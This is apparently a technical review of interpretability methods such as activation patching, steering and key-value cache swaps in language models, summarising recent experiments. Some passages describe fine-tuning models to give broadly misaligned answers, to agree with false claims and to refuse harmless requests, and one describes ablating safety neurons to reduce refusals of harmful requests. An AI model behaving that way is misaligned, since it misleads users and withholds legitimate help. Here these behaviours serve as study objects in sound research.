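| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering directly, no patch | 8.7% | 19.8% |
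| Correct when reasoning step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Questions that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of patches, lowest and highest layer | 18.2–32.7% | 24.4–35.3% |

The figures above 99% count a question as solved if any of its patches worked. With 100 tokens of reasoning, LLaMA gets roughly 1,600 attempts at each question. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, almost every question would be solved. The success rates by layer are more informative. They are still clearly above LLaMA's 8.7% without a patch, though the improvement is smaller for Qwen.

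After a successful patch, the target often wrote out the working that the instructions had forbidden. For example, one question asks when a bamboo plant, now 20 feet tall and growing 30 inches a day, will reach 600 inches. The donor's reasoning ignored the current height and gave 20 days. When the researchers inserted the donor's state from the word "find" at layer 7, the target converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted, divided and correctly answered 12.

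In LLaMA, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when they led to full written reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when they led to a bare answer, which is little better than no patch. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the inserted states carry information for solving the task. But the states could also work by making the model write out its reasoning and so solve the problem in the ordinary way. The bamboo answer fits this explanation, since the donor itself got the problem wrong.

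The position of the donor token offers some evidence for both explanations. In LLaMA, patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last (33.6% against 22.0%) and were more than twice as likely to produce full reasoning. When the target had enough room to write, the best single combination of token position and layer in the first quarter solved up to 80% of the questions, while none from the later quarters solved more than 24%. The donor has done little of the arithmetic that early, so the state may mainly trigger reasoning. When the target could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations. Some late states therefore seem to carry the answer or something close to it.

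To test whether any disturbance would have worked as well, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches in LLaMA, from 100 questions, and replaced each inserted state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still produced the correct answer, so the direction of the state mattered. But they ran this noise control only on patches that had already worked, so it doesn't show how often random vectors succeed in general, or how many questions at least one random vector would solve in a search of the same size. Inserting a state from the reasoning about a different question would better separate the two explanations, because that state could prompt the model to reason but wouldn't contain this question's solution.

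### Steering vectors trained for the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether a prompt-only intervention can control the content of an answer. Their method, PrOSV, adds a trained vector to a few prompt tokens and does not intervene during decoding. The aim is to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer while still following the user's instruction. The researchers train the vector's direction and strength together on example answers that contain the concept.

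To choose the positions, they trained vectors for ten concepts per model and tried several placements. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a very low grade on one pulls it down sharply. These are the best scores from a search over training settings:

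| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and generated tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt produced the highest concept scores but made the rest of the answer worse. Steering the last tokens worked better than steering the first, and steering both worked best.

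The researchers then tested steering the first two and last two prompt tokens on AxBench, a larger steering benchmark, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. With the better of two training objectives, PrOSV scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 on the three models, in the order of the table. Full-sequence vectors, which act on the prompt and every generated token, scored 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982 when trained the same way. The differences for the Gemma models are small compared with the standard deviation across concepts, which was about 0.35. More notably, steering four prompt tokens was enough to match steering every token.

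Steering only the prompt with PrOSV was not enough for every prompt. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a concept score of 0.61 with PrOSV and 1.35 with a full-sequence vector. The gap was smaller for Qwen, which scored 1.02 and 1.28. However, prompt-only steering reduced maths accuracy much less. Qwen solved 97% of the problems without steering, 79% with PrOSV and only 7% with a full-sequence vector.

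Bao and colleagues also warn that a full-sequence vector can't simply be moved to the prompt. Vectors trained for the two uses pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The strength would also have to be chosen again. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments on behaviours such as refusal and politeness, however, existing directions often worked from the last prompt token once they had adjusted the strength. Such behaviours may be easier to trigger than a specific topic. In either case, the failure of one vector on the prompt is weak evidence that the prompt can't control the behaviour.

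### When a prompt-only patch changes nothing

If a prompt-only patch leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have determined the relevant part of the answer during generation. Before concluding this, an experimenter should check that the patch changed anything. The donor's and target's states at the patched positions should differ by much more than rounding error, and the patch should persist into the decode steps.

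The patch may also have been too narrow. Given the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found, unpatched layers may supply what the patch removed. In the experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues, the instruction to give only a number also remained in the target's cache at unpatched positions, where every new token could attend to it. That may be one reason so many patches still led to a bare answer.

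A broad patch can test the code because part of its result is known in advance. If the prompts have the same length and the experimenter replaces the residual stream at every prompt position after one layer, the first new token must have the donor's probabilities, up to rounding. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake. Later tokens can still differ from the donor's because they read the target's original cache entries in the patched layer and earlier layers. Moving the patch to earlier layers leaves fewer of these entries, and a patch before the first layer should reproduce the donor's greedy text. If the broad patch transfers the behaviour and a narrow one does not, the prompt states contain the relevant information, but it is spread across several positions or components.

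If patching the prompt states doesn't restore the answer, those states may still be necessary, because the answer may depend on both them and an intermediate result that the model writes later. To test this, the experimenter can insert the failing run's prompt states into the passing run, which should then fail if the original states are necessary. To find the later contribution, the experimenter has to intervene after the prefill, while the model is writing.

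## What changes when every generated token is patched?

Patching every step also covers the generated text, which a prompt-only patch leaves to the target, and it shows something different from a single patch. If one patch at step 12 changes the answer, the state inserted at that step was enough to change it. If patching all 200 steps changes the answer, the result shows how the model behaves with one component altered throughout, but not which step mattered. The effect could come from one step, from several together, or from words the altered model generated early on that then influenced the rest of the text.

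Patching every generated token is more like replacing a part of the model than tracing the cause of one answer. It can show, for example, whether a model can still solve problems in writing without a particular set of attention heads. To find out when the model depends on those heads, researchers need to patch shorter stretches of tokens.

### What to insert at each step

The simplest replacement is a constant, such as zero, an average or another fixed vector. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.8 at "Madrid", 5.3 at the comma and 4.9 at "a". Setting it to zero moves it about 5 units away from the values that later layers normally receive. Setting it to its average of 5.0 moves it by at most 0.3 and removes only the variation between tokens.

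*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, avoids setting activations to zero for this reason. It replaces a neuron's activation with its average over safe requests and measures how much less likely the model becomes to refuse a harmful request. The average is constant, so positions don't have to be matched, but it can't carry anything specific to one answer.

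To make the donor's states vary with the text, an experimenter can either let the donor generate its own answer and copy its state at the same step, or feed it each of the target's tokens as the target generates them. Suppose the unpatched target writes "Madrid, a city in central Spain" and the donor, prompted about Italy, writes "Rome, which lies on the Tiber".

| Decode step | Target processes | Donor processes, writing its own text | Donor processes, in lockstep |
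|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madrid | Rome | Madrid |
| 2 | , | , | , |
| 3 | a | which | a |
| 4 | city | lies | city |

If the donor writes its own text, the two runs match by chance at step 2 and differ at step 3. The donor's state at "which" predicts a verb, but a noun should follow "a" in the target, so the patch may push the target towards "Madrid, a lies". In a longer answer to a maths problem, one run may still be restating the question at step 12 while the other is giving the result.

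The answers may also differ in length. If the donor stops after eight tokens, it has no state for step 12. Repeating its last state is a poor substitute, because that state led the donor to stop and may make the target stop too. Garbled output under this design is therefore weak evidence about the component, since badly matched steps could also cause it.

Running the donor and target in lockstep avoids the mismatch between their texts. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) does this in a method called dynamic activation patching, where the donor is a version of the model with extra preference training and the target is a version without it. At each step, the donor processes the current text, the target processes the same text with the donor's values in selected neurons, and the target's next token is added to the text for both. Any difference between their activations then comes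 from the models and not from different words. The donor has to run alongside the target because the patched target's output isn't known in advance.

Lockstep is less natural when the donor and target are the same model with different prompts, because the Italian run's states may also reflect the false statement "The capital of Italy is Madrid".

### When a patch copies the donor's words

The model uses the state at the newest token to choose the next one, so a patch there can insert the donor's next token along with whatever the experimenter meant to transfer. After the last layer, the logits depend only on this state, so replacing it with the donor's state gives the target exactly the donor's next-token probabilities.

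Suppose the donor wrote "Rome, which lies on the Tiber" by greedy decoding, and the experimenter inserts the donor's final-layer states into the target, starting when the target processes "Madrid". The target will write "Madrid, which lies on the Tiber". It has only repeated the donor's words one at a time, though the result may look as if the patch transferred the donor's knowledge of Rome.

In earlier layers, the copying is less exact because the remaining layers combine the donor's state with the target's own cache, but late states can still largely determine the next word. Lockstep doesn't remove the problem either. If the patch replaces the whole final-layer state at every step, the target writes what the donor would have written after the same text. Success is then guaranteed, so it doesn't show where in the model the behaviour comes from. Patching an earlier layer or a narrower component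 is more informative.

One check is to take the donor's states from an unrelated question. If the states carry politeness, those from a polite answer about baking should make the answer about Spain more polite without adding anything about baking. The experimenter can also look for phrases that appear in both the patched text and the donor's text but not in the clean text.

### Which cache entries the intervention changes

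An experimenter who patches "at every step" may also be patching the prompt, and may or may not be letting the patched states into the cache. These choices give three designs:

| Design | Prompt entries in the cache | Entries for generated tokens | State that yields the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Altered | Altered | Patched |
| Output only | Unaltered | Altered | Patched |
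| Current step, with an unpatched cache | Unaltered | Unaltered | Patched |

"Altered" applies only to layers above the patch, as with any residual-stream patch. If the patch comes after the final layer, no layers are above it, so the last two designs are the same.

Papers don't always make clear which design they use. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, describes adding a steering vector "at every token position" during generation, which could mean either of the first two designs. It does include a useful control run with the steering strength set to zero, to check whether the experimental software alone changes the answers.

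*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* uses the output-only design. The task is to predict the results of obfuscated programs, which behave like the originals but are harder to read. During decoding, the method increases the attention weights on relevant code in selected late-layer heads, then rescales the weights so that they still add up to one. It leaves the prefill unchanged because the goal is to change how the model uses the prompt without changing how the model encodes it.

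Obfuscating one set of Java programs lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's first-attempt accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering raised it to 77.4%. The study compares steering with no steering and with a written hint to focus on the same code, but neither comparison shows whether leaving the prefill unsteered helped. Steering also alters the cache during generation, because it changes each new token's state and therefore the keys and values that later layers store for it.

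The experimenter can keep the cache unpatched by processing each new token twice. An ordinary pass supplies the keys and values for the cache, and a patched pass supplies only the logits that determine the next token. The two passes are identical up to the patched layer, so only the layers above it need to run twice. Running the model without a cache and patching only the newest position on each pass gives the same result, but more slowly. In either case, the patch can still influence later text by changing which tokens are chosen, but not through stored states.

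### Sequential multi-head patching

Another way to handle mismatched steps is to insert states from many donor steps at one position that both runs share. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) did this with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems. The donor run reasoned step by step and the target run answered directly, but the prompts led both to introduce the result with "The answer is".

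For each token of the donor's reasoning, the researchers took the output of one attention head and inserted it in the target just after that phrase. They repeated this for every head in every layer. "Sequential" refers to the series of donor tokens, not to patching at every generation step. Each test changes one position in a single forward pass and measures only the first token of the answer.

No single head had much effect, so the researchers grouped the donor tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and inserted the outputs of all the selected heads together. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the target's next-token probabilities were from the donor's. Here, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of about 0.693.

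| States inserted in the target | Average divergence from the reasoning run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 |
| From reasoning about the same question | 0.2415 |
| From reasoning about another question | 0.2594 |

Patching with reasoning about another question achieved 88% of the improvement. Most of the shift therefore doesn't require this question's numbers or intermediate results, and may reflect something more general, such as the model's readiness to give an answer after working. The 0.018 difference between the two kinds of donor is hard to interpret with 32 problems because the divergence varies so much between problems. After patching with reasoning about the same question, it was 0.002 for one problem and 0.630 for another.

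The effect on the correct answer was smaller. The researchers separately chose heads by how much each head increased the correct token's lead over its closest rival. Patching these heads recovered an average of 17.8% of the difference in this lead between the direct and reasoning runs.

As a control, Dura and colleagues inserted random activations, ranked the heads by the results, and patched the best ones at the same time. This didn't reproduce the improvement, which makes it less likely that any disturbance would have produced it. However, the control had fewer chances to succeed because it tried one random vector per head, while the main search could choose among several parts of speech for each head.

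The study's every-step intervention came afterwards. The researchers set the selected heads to zero throughout the written reasoning and counted the correct answers:

| Heads set to zero at every step | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The same number of random heads | 12 |
| Heads selected using random activations | 4 |
| Heads selected using the donor's reasoning | 0 |

The difference between 12 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. The conditions use the same problems, so we can apply an exact sign test, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005. For the difference between 4 and 0, the p-value is 0.125. The sample is therefore large enough to show that the selected heads matter more than random heads, but not that they matter more than heads chosen for their response to noise.

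The heads also aren't specific to step-by-step reasoning. When the model only had to complete a sum, zeroing the selected heads reduced the number of correct answers from 11 to 3, while zeroing random heads left it at 11. In some of the failed written solutions, the model lost the phrase "The answer is", mixed in material from the example in the prompt, or corrupted numbers. Any of these errors could spoil an answer even if most of the reasoning were intact, and intervening at every step can't show where the solution first went wrong.

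### How repeated interventions build up

When a model caches its altered states, each new token receives the intervention directly and also attends to the altered entries of earlier tokens. Researchers sometimes call the damage these stored states do to later text "cache contamination". *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* aims to avoid this build-up by editing the cache only once.

The share of altered entries grows as the model generates text. Suppose the prompt has 100 unaltered tokens and attention is spread evenly over all earlier tokens. Altered entries then receive 9% of the attention after 10 generated tokens, 75% after 300 and 98% after 6,000. If the experimenter also alters the prompt, altered entries receive all the attention from the start. Real attention is far from even, but the example shows why an output-only intervention may take time to reach its full effect.

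The cache can amplify a change only so far, because an altered entry affects later tokens' entries only in higher layers. A change can therefore pass from token to token through the cache at most as many times as there are layers above the intervention. Generated tokens don't have this limit, because each one enters at the bottom of the model and can affect every layer. If an answer keeps getting worse over thousands of tokens, the text itself is a plausible cause.

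Replacing a whole state also limits the build-up more than steering does, because it discards whatever the target had accumulated at the patched layer. With either method, the layers above still read the altered entries.

*SYNC* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model towards several personas, reports that the effects of steering add up non-linearly across layers and steps. As the text grows, some layers respond more strongly to steering and others less. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* compares repeated activation steering with a single cache edit on school maths problems, using greedy decoding. Repeated steering was more accurate for three of six models and less accurate for the other three, so these results don't show that the build-up makes steering at every step worse overall.

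### Twenty turns of conversation

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested steering over much longer outputs in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For each method, they held 30 conversations of 20 turns with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing up to 300 tokens per reply. They aimed to work a concept, such as islands or mathematical operations, into every reply. The cache persisted throughout each conversation, and later questions referred back to earlier turns. A language model judged whether each reply was fluent and contained the concept.

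The table compares the first three turns with the last three. The ordinary vector is a difference between average states. The researchers designed the filtered vector to leave out variation that the concept shares with other topics.

| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered steering vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
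| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

With the ordinary vector, the concept appeared as often at the end of the conversation as at the start, but the replies became repetitive. With the filtered vector, added to the model's states by the same code, the replies lost much less fluency. Repeated steering therefore doesn't have to ruin a long conversation. The researchers chose the settings for each method using only the first turn, so a strength that worked for one reply may have been too high for twenty.

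Xenos and colleagues link the decline to the persistent cache, but their results don't separate the effect of altered cache entries from the effect of bad text already in the conversation. Once a conversation contains several repetitive replies, even an unsteered model may continue the pattern. *LoopGuard* (2026) studies repetition loops that arise without steering, so a loop alone is not evidence of a contaminated cache.

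To separate the effect of the earlier text from that of the stored keys and values, an experimenter could take the first 19 turns of a steered conversation and process the same text again without steering, which would produce a new cache. The model would then write the last reply twice with steering active, once from the original cache and once from the new one. Because the earlier text is the same in both cases, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the stored keys and values. A third reply, written from the new cache without steering, would show how well the unsteered model can continue from that text.

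The same procedure is a simple remedy for contamination. Recomputing the conversation without steering before each reply removes the altered entries from earlier turns, but it requires processing the history again. It wouldn't repair repetitive text already in the conversation.

### When the effect fades or the model reverses it

Long conversations can also weaken an intervention. *DIAL* (2026), a trained steering method, intervened on every token while a model answered ten unrelated requests in one conversation. The concept score fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10, and over those turns it was 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked separately. The method was trained only on single replies, so it may not have learned to work with a long history. Still, if build-up were the main effect, the concept should have become stronger.

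A model may also cancel an injection almost immediately. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed the states in layer 24 or 28 of a 32-layer model towards a persona. In three of four settings, the next pass reversed 98–100% of the push. The architecture may explain much of this. When the model processes the next token, the layers up to the injection read only unaltered cache entries, so the earlier push can reach the injected layer only through the chosen words. The layers above can still read the altered entries, but a measurement at the injected layer would miss any effect this has.

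The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed under steering are a different kind of recovery because the model writes out its correction. Switching off a set of internal features associated with self-correction reduced these restarts by 25%, so they contribute to the recovery but don't account for most of it. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would not have counted cases where the model drifted back to the question without saying so.

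## What does swapping the key-value cache show?

Steering or patching changes the cache as a side effect, whether it targets generated tokens or only the prompt. A cache swap edits the stored keys and values directly. It is a natural way to test how earlier tokens influence later ones, because in a standard transformer earlier tokens can affect a new token's computation only through the cache.

### What a swap replaces

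Suppose an experimenter waits until the model has chosen "Madrid" and then, before decode step 1, replaces the cache entries for all five prompt tokens, in every layer, with those from "The capital of Italy is". Only the word "Madrid" remains from the original run, so the model will continue as if it had read "The capital of Italy is Madrid".

Swapping the entire cache between two prompts in one model has the same result as typing the donor prompt, so it reveals little. A swap is more informative if it covers only some layers or positions, happens partway through the answer, or uses a donor cache from a model with different weights.

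A residual-stream patch at one layer changes a different set of entries:

| | Residual-stream patch at "Spain" after layer 20, during prefill | Swap of the entries for "Spain" in all layers, after prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for "Spain", layers 1–20 | Unchanged | Replaced |
| Entries for "Spain", higher layers | Computed from the patched state | Replaced |
| Entries for "is" | Can change from layer 22 upwards | Unchanged |
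| First new token | Can change | Can't change |

The patch spreads because the model uses it to compute activations for the rest of the prompt. The swap leaves the other stored entries unchanged, since the model never recomputes them, and affects only the tokens that the model processes afterwards.

A few experimental models also carry information forward outside the cache. Latent-reasoning models feed a hidden state, instead of a word, into the next step. *SCIT* (2026) inserted cached values from another problem into two such models based on GPT-2 and checked whether their final answers changed accordingly. In one model, 98% did, whether or not the patch also replaced the hidden state. In the other, patching the cache alone changed about 63% of the answers, and patching both the cache and the hidden state changed 99%.

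### Swapping part of a prompt

Replacing the cache entries for "Spain" doesn't necessarily remove all the information about the country, because the entries for "is" may already contain some of it.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) measured this effect with prompts for a customer-service agent. A line near the top gives the user's role, and a later rule forbids refunds for suspended users. Li processed the prompt with the role "verified admin", then replaced only the cache entries for the role, two tokens out of about 958, with those for "suspended user". The model still acted on the old role. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the decision after a fresh prefill with the new role, the swap scored -0.03 on Llama 3.1 8B, while recomputing everything after the role scored 1.

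Much of the information was in a few later positions, such as the punctuation at the end of a rule. Swapping the entries at the eight most influential of these positions scored 0.74–0.79 across three models, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones. Li also kept the role the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct action. Swapping the entries after that word reversed the decision almost completely, while swapping the entries for the word itself did nothing. The later entries therefore held a conclusion the model had already reached, in addition to any copy of the role.

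The two-token swap had no effect when Qwen3-8B answered directly, but it was enough to produce the new decision when the model reasoned in writing first, because the model could attend to the role again while reasoning. In one recorded case, the reasoning took 926 tokens, compared with 249 after a fresh prefill. A swap that fails a one-token test may therefore still change a longer answer.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that later cache entries also preserve connections between facts. In one example, the prompt first names Mike Mignola, an employee of Dark Horse Comics, as a character's creator, and then replaces him with Andrew Stanton of Pixar. The researchers hid the old records from the model's attention and asked questions about the earlier situation. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% correctly, compared with 88% when it could attend to the records. When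 they also recomputed the later entries with the old records hidden, accuracy fell to 33%. To remove a word's influence completely, an experimenter therefore has to replace or recompute the entries after it too.

### Positions and prompt lengths

A stored key also contains its position. The models in these studies use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on where the token stands. If $R$ is the rotation for one position, a query $q$ at position $s$ and a key $k$ at position $t$ produce the score

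$$(R^{s}q)^{\top}(R^{t}k)=q^{\top}R^{\,t-s}k,$$

leaving out a scaling factor. The score depends only on the distance between the tokens, but the cache usually stores the key after its rotation. As *KVBoost* (2026) explains, a key from position 50 needs a further rotation of 1,000 positions before the model can use it at position 1,050. Values have no rotation and need no correction.

Leaving out the correction can ruin an experiment. When Li moved a stored passage to a new position in a prompt, the model's decisions matched those after a full recomputation in 78% of cases with the correction and 18% without it. Moving entries with the correction seems to do little harm. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it changed accuracy on questions about the earlier situation by at most 1.2 percentage points. Some software stores keys unrotated and rotates them when the model uses them, as *Adaptive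 KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes. An experimenter has to know whether the cached keys are already rotated to avoid rotating them twice or not at all.

Prompts of different lengths cause a related problem. "The capital of the Czech Republic is" has seven tokens, so if its cache replaces the five entries from the Spain prompt, "Madrid" should move from position 6 to position 8. Otherwise the model will treat "Madrid" as coming before the donor prompt's last word. If the swap covers only some layers, the others still hold five entries, and no single position for "Madrid" is right for both sets of layers. Prompts of equal length avoid these problems.

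### Models with a running state

In some recent models, much of the cache has no separate entry for each token that could be swapped. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model in which only one layer in four uses ordinary attention. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size matrix and updates it at each new token. *TokenGate* (2026) points out that one can't remove individual tokens from such a matrix.

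An experimenter can still install the donor's matrix as it stood after a chosen token and let the target continue from there. If the matrix comes from just after "The capital of Italy", for example, the target processes "is" itself. But the experimenter can't replace only the country and keep the target's stored result for "is", because the matrix combines them.

Each Gated DeltaNet layer also keeps a short history of its inputs from the last few tokens. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that the matrix, this history and the ordinary keys and values must all describe the same text. They set only the history to zero in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, let the model read four tokens, and then restored one part of its state. Four tokens later, the model's predictions were much closer to normal if they had restored the matrix (a KL divergence of 0.007) than if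 they had restored the history (0.070). The faulty history had soon disappeared, but the model had already used it to update the matrix.

Zhou and colleagues hid old records from Qwen3.8-27B only in the ordinary attention layers, so the records could still influence the answer through the matrix that holds the running state.

### Exchanging caches between a model and its fine-tune

A behaviour learned in fine-tuning could arise when the model processes the prompt or when it chooses new words. To distinguish between these, Loos and Eberle swapped key-value caches between fine-tuned models and their base models. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each on 12 tasks with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

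| Group | Behaviours that the models learned |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Replying in German; writing without capitals; refusing harmless requests; reasoning step by step when told to give only a number |
| Dispositions | Giving broadly misaligned answers (three versions, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports); agreeing with false claims |
| Capabilities | Extracting data as JSON; converting requests into labelled trees (semantic parsing); transcribing Georgian; transcribing Hungarian |

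The researchers swapped caches in both directions, covering the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and all generated tokens. Both models processed the same text, so the caches matched in both positions and words. When Sun and colleagues transplanted a cache between two personas, the donor cache contained different words. For Qwen3.5, where 24 of the 32 layers use Gated DeltaNet, the swap included those layers' running states. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and the researchers sampled 20 completions per prompt in every condition.

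With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base models generally adopted the conventions, although Qwen2.5 wrote without capitals only about 48% of the time. The dispositions also transferred substantially once the swap covered the whole prompt or all tokens. For instance, Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model did so 0.0% of the time with its own cache and 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache for all tokens. JSON extraction and semantic parsing didn't transfer, and the transcription tasks transferred only partly.

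In the other direction, the fine-tuned models lost most of the conventions and dispositions when they used the base model's cache. They mostly kept their capabilities, but they got worse at JSON extraction and parsing when the swap included generated tokens.

Loos and Eberle summarise the results by asking, for each behaviour, whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient to produce it in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour without that cache.

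| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| **Cache is insufficient** | Misalignment on Qwen, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, semantic parsing, Georgian, Hungarian |

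The two questions correspond to denoising and noising. In the top left, the behaviour depends only on the cache. In the bottom right, it depends only on the weights used during decoding. The fine-tuned weights also produced the fine-tuned cache, so "in the weights" refers only to their effect during decoding. In the top right, either the cache or the weights are enough to produce the behaviour, and in the bottom left both are needed.

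The categories simplify some of the results. Lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 moved only partway in either direction, and agreement with false claims depended on how much of the cache the swap covered. Base Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often despite the instruction, so the top-right result is weak evidence that fine-tuning created two independent ways to do it.

The split plausibly arises because the base model can already reply in German or refuse a request when given an ordinary instruction. The JSON task requires field names and codes that appear only in the training data, and the parsing task uses 117 intents and 77 other labels that the prompt never lists. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for behaviours that transfer, LoRA may act like learned steering that the model writes into its prompt representations. They don't rule out that a cache can carry a capability, since other researchers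 have trained caches specifically for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

The parsing result for all tokens also needs careful interpretation. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache throughout, 41% of the outputs on Qwen3.5, 34% on Llama and 17% on Qwen2.5 ended in loops of repeated labels or closing brackets. These loops show that the swap disrupted the output, but they are weaker evidence that the base cache lacked specific knowledge about parsing. Loops were mostly absent elsewhere. A language model graded the coherence of the outputs for the conventions and for agreement with false claims, giving average scores of 97–99 out of 100.

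### Which positions carry the behaviour

To find where in the text the effect arises, Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time. They fed the target a completion that the donor had written, using the donor's cache for the first $k$ positions and the target's own from there on. At each later position in the answer, they compared the target's next-token distribution with those of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text. The score is

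$$s(k)=\frac{\bar D_B(k)}{\bar D_F(k)+\bar D_B(k)},$$

where $\bar D_B$ is the average KL divergence from the patched distribution to the base model's distribution, and $\bar D_F$ is the average divergence to the fine-tuned model's. A score of 0 means that the predictions match the base model, and 1 means that they match the fine-tuned model. The comparison uses the sampling temperature and leaves out tokens that the patched model would never sample under top-p.

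If $\bar D_B$ is 0.6 and $\bar D_F$ is 0.2, the score is 0.75. Divergences of 6 and 2 also give 0.75, even though the patched model is then far from both. A swap that damages the predictions can receive the same score as one that transfers the behaviour. The score also describes predictions on a fixed text, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the model would express the behaviour when generating its own text. In this study, however, the curves generally agreed with the results from sampled completions.

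When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 was the donor, the score for several behaviours, including German and lowercase writing, rose quickly within the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's message. The largest jumps came at a few chat template markers and at "Qwen," in the model's description of itself. The user's message mostly added little. The markers between that message and the answer, especially the last one, added a moderate shift for most conventions and a large one for the dispositions. That explains why including one more token in the swap affected misalignment so much.

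Qwen3.5 has no system prompt in these experiments. Almost all the change for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens just before the answer. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for everything up to the end of the user's message, it scored only 0.02–0.17.

These positions hold the same tokens in every training example, so fine-tuning may teach the model to store a behaviour there, where it is always available to later tokens. However, the sweep can't show how much effect swapping one of these positions alone would have. Each jump measures what a token adds after all earlier positions have been swapped, and the donor's entry for that token also reflects what the donor computed at those earlier positions.

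### How the training recipe changes the result

A fine-tuned model's reliance on its cache depends strongly on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle tested this mainly with German replies on Qwen2.5, swapping the cache for every prompt token except the last. With the fine-tuned cache, the base model replied in German 78–97% of the time at LoRA learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2\cdot10^{-4}$. At $4\cdot10^{-4}$, the figure was 32% partway through training, before the run became unstable. With the base cache, the fine-tuned model never or almost never replied in German at learning rates up to the default of $10^{-5}$, but did so 64% of the time at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2\cdot10^{-4}$. Raising the learning rate therefore moved the behaviour from the top left of the table to the top right.

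Training every weight instead of using LoRA had a similar effect at learning rates about eight times lower. At $10^{-5}$, the fully fine-tuned model replied in German 60–62% of the time when it read the base model's cache. At $3\cdot10^{-5}$, it did so 97% of the time, while the base model replied in German only 21% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's cache. At this higher rate, the behaviour depended mostly on the weights active during decoding, although the outward behaviour was the same.

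LoRA's rank, which sets the number of trainable values, mattered only at higher learning rates. At $5\cdot10^{-5}$, the fine-tuned model using the base model's cache still gave 10–17% of its replies in German for ranks up to 8, and 65% for rank 512. JSON extraction and parsing were less sensitive to the training settings. Even at a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-4}$, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache produced neither behavior.

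The finding that German replies are "in the cache" thus partly reflects gentle LoRA training. It would be risky to apply it to a model with an unknown training history, or to assume that replacing the prompt's cache will remove an unwanted behaviour.

### Replacing the prompt during an answer

Exchanging caches between two models shows what fine-tuning added. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) used swaps within one model to study when it stops needing its prompt. They let the model write normally for $W$ decode steps, then replaced the cache entries for the whole prompt in layer $L$ and every layer above it. They kept the original entries in lower layers and for all tokens the model had already generated. The model then finished its answer from the altered cache.

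The researchers either set all the keys and values to zero or replaced them with those from a second prompt. The second prompt had the usual chat template, but in place of the user's question it had the filler "a", repeated until the two prompts had the same length. Because the second prompt did not contain the question, even its entries for the template held no information about it.

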